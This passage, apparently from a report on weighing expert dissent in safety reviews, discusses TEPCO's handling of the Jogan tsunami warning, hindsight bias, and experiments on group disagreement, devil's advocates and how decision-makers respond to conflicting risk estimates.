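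A TEPCO official replied that the company had allowed for a much more recent magnitude 7.9 earthquake. According to minutes that DW describes, TEPCO also said there were no records of significant damage from the Jogan earthquake, especially near Fukushima. Okamura said he didn't see how the company could draw that conclusion. A NISA official promised to follow up, and at its next meeting the group approved TEPCO's report. A press report quoted in Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011) says none of the seven panel members assigned to the plant was a tsunami expert. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

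Okamura's warning, if correct, would have changed the decision, and physical evidence supported it. TEPCO's answer was weak because few detailed records survive from ninth-century Fukushima, so TEPCO could have given the same answer whether or not the wave had reached that coast.

TEPCO had looked into the Jogan tsunami, however. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, it made preliminary calculations about the tsunami in December 2008 and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to consider it. In April 2009 Satake concluded that researchers needed more surveys to settle where the earthquake had started. TEPCO then ran its own survey and, according to its chronology (TEPCO, 2011), found no Jogan sediment in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. Using court records, Okuyama (2024) found large differences in how TEPCO's employees and executives saw the tsunami risk in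 2008 and 2009. A reviewer who saw only the company's official answer would not have known about these differences.

TEPCO and NISA handled the last of the five questions worst. TEPCO referred the matter for further study and postponed any protection while the reactors kept running, which left the public carrying the risk. When a system is already operating, waiting for more evidence means letting it continue to run. TEPCO could have moved or waterproofed some of the backup power supplies while the researchers continued. It had also passed up an earlier chance to learn more. The Japan Times (2018) reports a former NISA official's testimony that, nine years before the accident, TEPCO turned down the agency's request to simulate a powerful tsunami.

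#### Weights from a questionnaire

TEPCO had used the civil engineers' society's 2002 guidelines to estimate the largest likely tsunami. The society was also developing a probabilistic method, and in 2007 its tsunami subcommittee proposed a logic tree and tried it on the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan. Specialists disagreed about some of the hypotheses, such as whether a certain type of earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench or only where it had happened before. In those cases, the subcommittee took the branch weights from a questionnaire sent to tsunami and earthquake experts.

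American seismologists had warned against treating a hazard study as a poll, and this case shows why. Suppose 30 per cent of respondents think a great earthquake is possible off Fukushima, and that if they are right, a wave will exceed the plant's defences once in 1,000 years. If everyone else puts the risk at zero, weighting the views by votes gives a rate of 0.0003 a year. Most respondents would have learned from the same catalogue of historical earthquakes, so their votes were far from independent. The survey's weight would also stay at 30 per cent until the next questionnaire, even if somebody found a new layer of sediment that might justify a higher weight immediately.

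### Guarding against hindsight

Okamura, the lone expert in the June 2009 transcript, was only partly right, so his case does not show that a reviewer should always side with the dissenter. Okamura (2013) acknowledges in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* that the 2011 earthquake was larger than the one his team had estimated from the Jogan deposits. A reviewer who fully accepted his model in 2009 would still have expected too small an earthquake.

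Other lone experts have been wrong. Around 1980 Brian Brady, a scientist at the US Bureau of Mines, predicted that enormous earthquakes would strike off the coast of Peru in 1981. He based his theory on how rock fractures in mines and laboratories. The council that evaluated earthquake predictions for the US government heard his case in January 1981 and judged the evidence too speculative. The prediction caused great alarm in Lima, but the earthquakes did not happen.

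Okamura and Brady were both government scientists who warned of a disaster that most colleagues did not expect. A reviewer could have told the two cases apart beforehand, because other geologists could dig up and date the sediment that Okamura relied on, whereas Brady needed his listeners to accept that a theory about small pieces of rock also held for a fault hundreds of kilometres long.

A third dissent, from 2002, shows how much an outcome can affect a reader's judgement. According to a ruling published by Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026), a specialist wrote to the chairman of the government's earthquake committee just after the committee had issued a long-term assessment. He wanted the committee to say that this assessment was far less certain than its earlier ones for other areas, and he thought it dangerous to put such uncertain results straight into hazard maps.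 The chairman replied within two weeks that the committee recognised the problem and would study how to present the uncertainty.

The committee itself accepted that the assessment was very uncertain, and the 2011 disaster does not show otherwise. The letter looks like a mistake after 2011 because it asked people to rely less on a warning about the same coast. The error would have been to ignore the warning because it was very uncertain, since not knowing whether a great earthquake can happen near a reactor is a reason to protect the reactor.

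Good outcomes can mislead reviewers too. If the dissenter on the grid panel is right that the yearly risk of a serious failure is 0.01, the system still has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Anyone judging how well a past reviewer weighed a dissent should look at the evidence and replies available on the day of the decision.

### Does dissent improve group decisions?

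A dissent may be valuable even if it is wrong, because it can make the majority examine its own case more carefully. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* by asking students in groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the information so that every student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. A group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

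The researchers asked the students for their individual choices, used those choices to form groups, and let each group discuss until it agreed. They analysed 135 groups.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three had the full information | 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
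| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed did better than unanimous groups, even when every member was wrong at first. They talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the unanimous groups, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, against 54 per cent. One unanimous group chose its pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two did not differ significantly from groups in which all three disagreed.

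The gap between 7 and 26 per cent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and an earlier experiment did not find the same effect. In that 1985 study, by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 12 per cent of groups given conflicting information found the best answer, against 24 per cent of groups whose information favoured one wrong answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the earlier study tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which didn't work well, while their own study established what each student preferred before forming the groups. Their groups also had an advantage over most safety panels because they always had enough information to find the right answer.

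*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) used a similar design with AI agents. Each agent had some documents that the others could not see. In every round, it gave a private estimate, published an answer to the group and could share one of its documents. Discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves. This result may not apply to people, but it still matters because developers increasingly use AI agents in review work.

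#### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

A developer with no dissenters might ask somebody to play the part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works as well, and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. The experimenters had secretly written all the messages that appeared to come from the other members. Everyone began by favouring a low sum. Some then read arguments for a high sum from a person who seemed to believe in it, while others read the same arguments from a person whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, but those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for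 their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, which compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. One devil's advocate was known to believe the position she argued, and she used the same script as the sincere dissenter. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Nemeth suggests that a person who speaks up unasked shows courage, and that nobody can hope to persuade someone who is playing a role. Her account doesn't give effect sizes, and people who list more ideas don't necessarily make better decisions.

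An assigned critic may still be better than none. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams in free discussion, though they also had more personal conflict. In another experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only evidence that supported their favourite option. A developer should first look for a qualified person who already doubts the system, and appoint a critic only if it can't find one. The outside team that set out to show that Google DeepMind's model was unsafe was partly a devil's advocate, though its members did not follow a script and reported doubts of their own.

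#### Teams at work

Results from ordinary workplaces are less encouraging. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, a meta-analysis, Yuan, Yin and Sun found a slightly negative correlation of −0.09 between disagreement over a team's task and the team's performance. A 2003 review of 25 samples had found a correlation of −0.23, and a 2012 review of 95 samples had found one near zero. The correlation also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80 per cent of settings the true correlation is between −0.48 and 0.30. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) likewise notes that four decades of research on disagreement among managers had produced no consistent findings.

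These correlations can't show that disagreement made the teams worse, because a team that is already failing has more to argue about. The correlation between disagreement and performance was also more negative when team members rated their own performance, and when arguments over the work went together with personal hostility. A reviewer who wants to keep a dispute about the system from becoming personal will probably do better with written objections to particular claims, and written replies, than with a confrontation in a meeting.

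### How decision-makers respond to conflicting estimates

How a reviewer reports a disagreement can change what people do about it. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton and colleagues tested this by asking professional insurers in the United States to set premiums under different kinds of advice. Sometimes the expert groups agreed on a range of probabilities but not on a figure within it. At other times each group gave a precise figure, and the figures differed.

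The insurers charged more when the experts conflicted, or agreed only on a range, than when the experts agreed on a single probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts conflicted than when the experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less. A board might therefore be more cautious about a catastrophic risk if it reads that "one group says 0.00004 and the other says 0.01" than if it reads that "the experts put the risk between 0.00004 and 0.01". But insurers can raise their price, while a board often has to say yes or no, so the result may not carry over directly.

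The public may react the opposite way. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces support for environmental policies, so people who hear that experts disagree may decide that nobody knows and nothing needs to be done. Developers could use either effect to steer a decision by choosing how to describe the disagreement.

The wording matters less if the reviewer includes the calculation. For the grid system, the reviewer could write that one expert puts the risk at 0.01 and the others average 0.00004, and that a delay is worthwhile if the first expert has at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. The reviewer could then put that chance at, say, 30 per cent and give reasons. A board member who disagrees would have to explain which figure is wrong.
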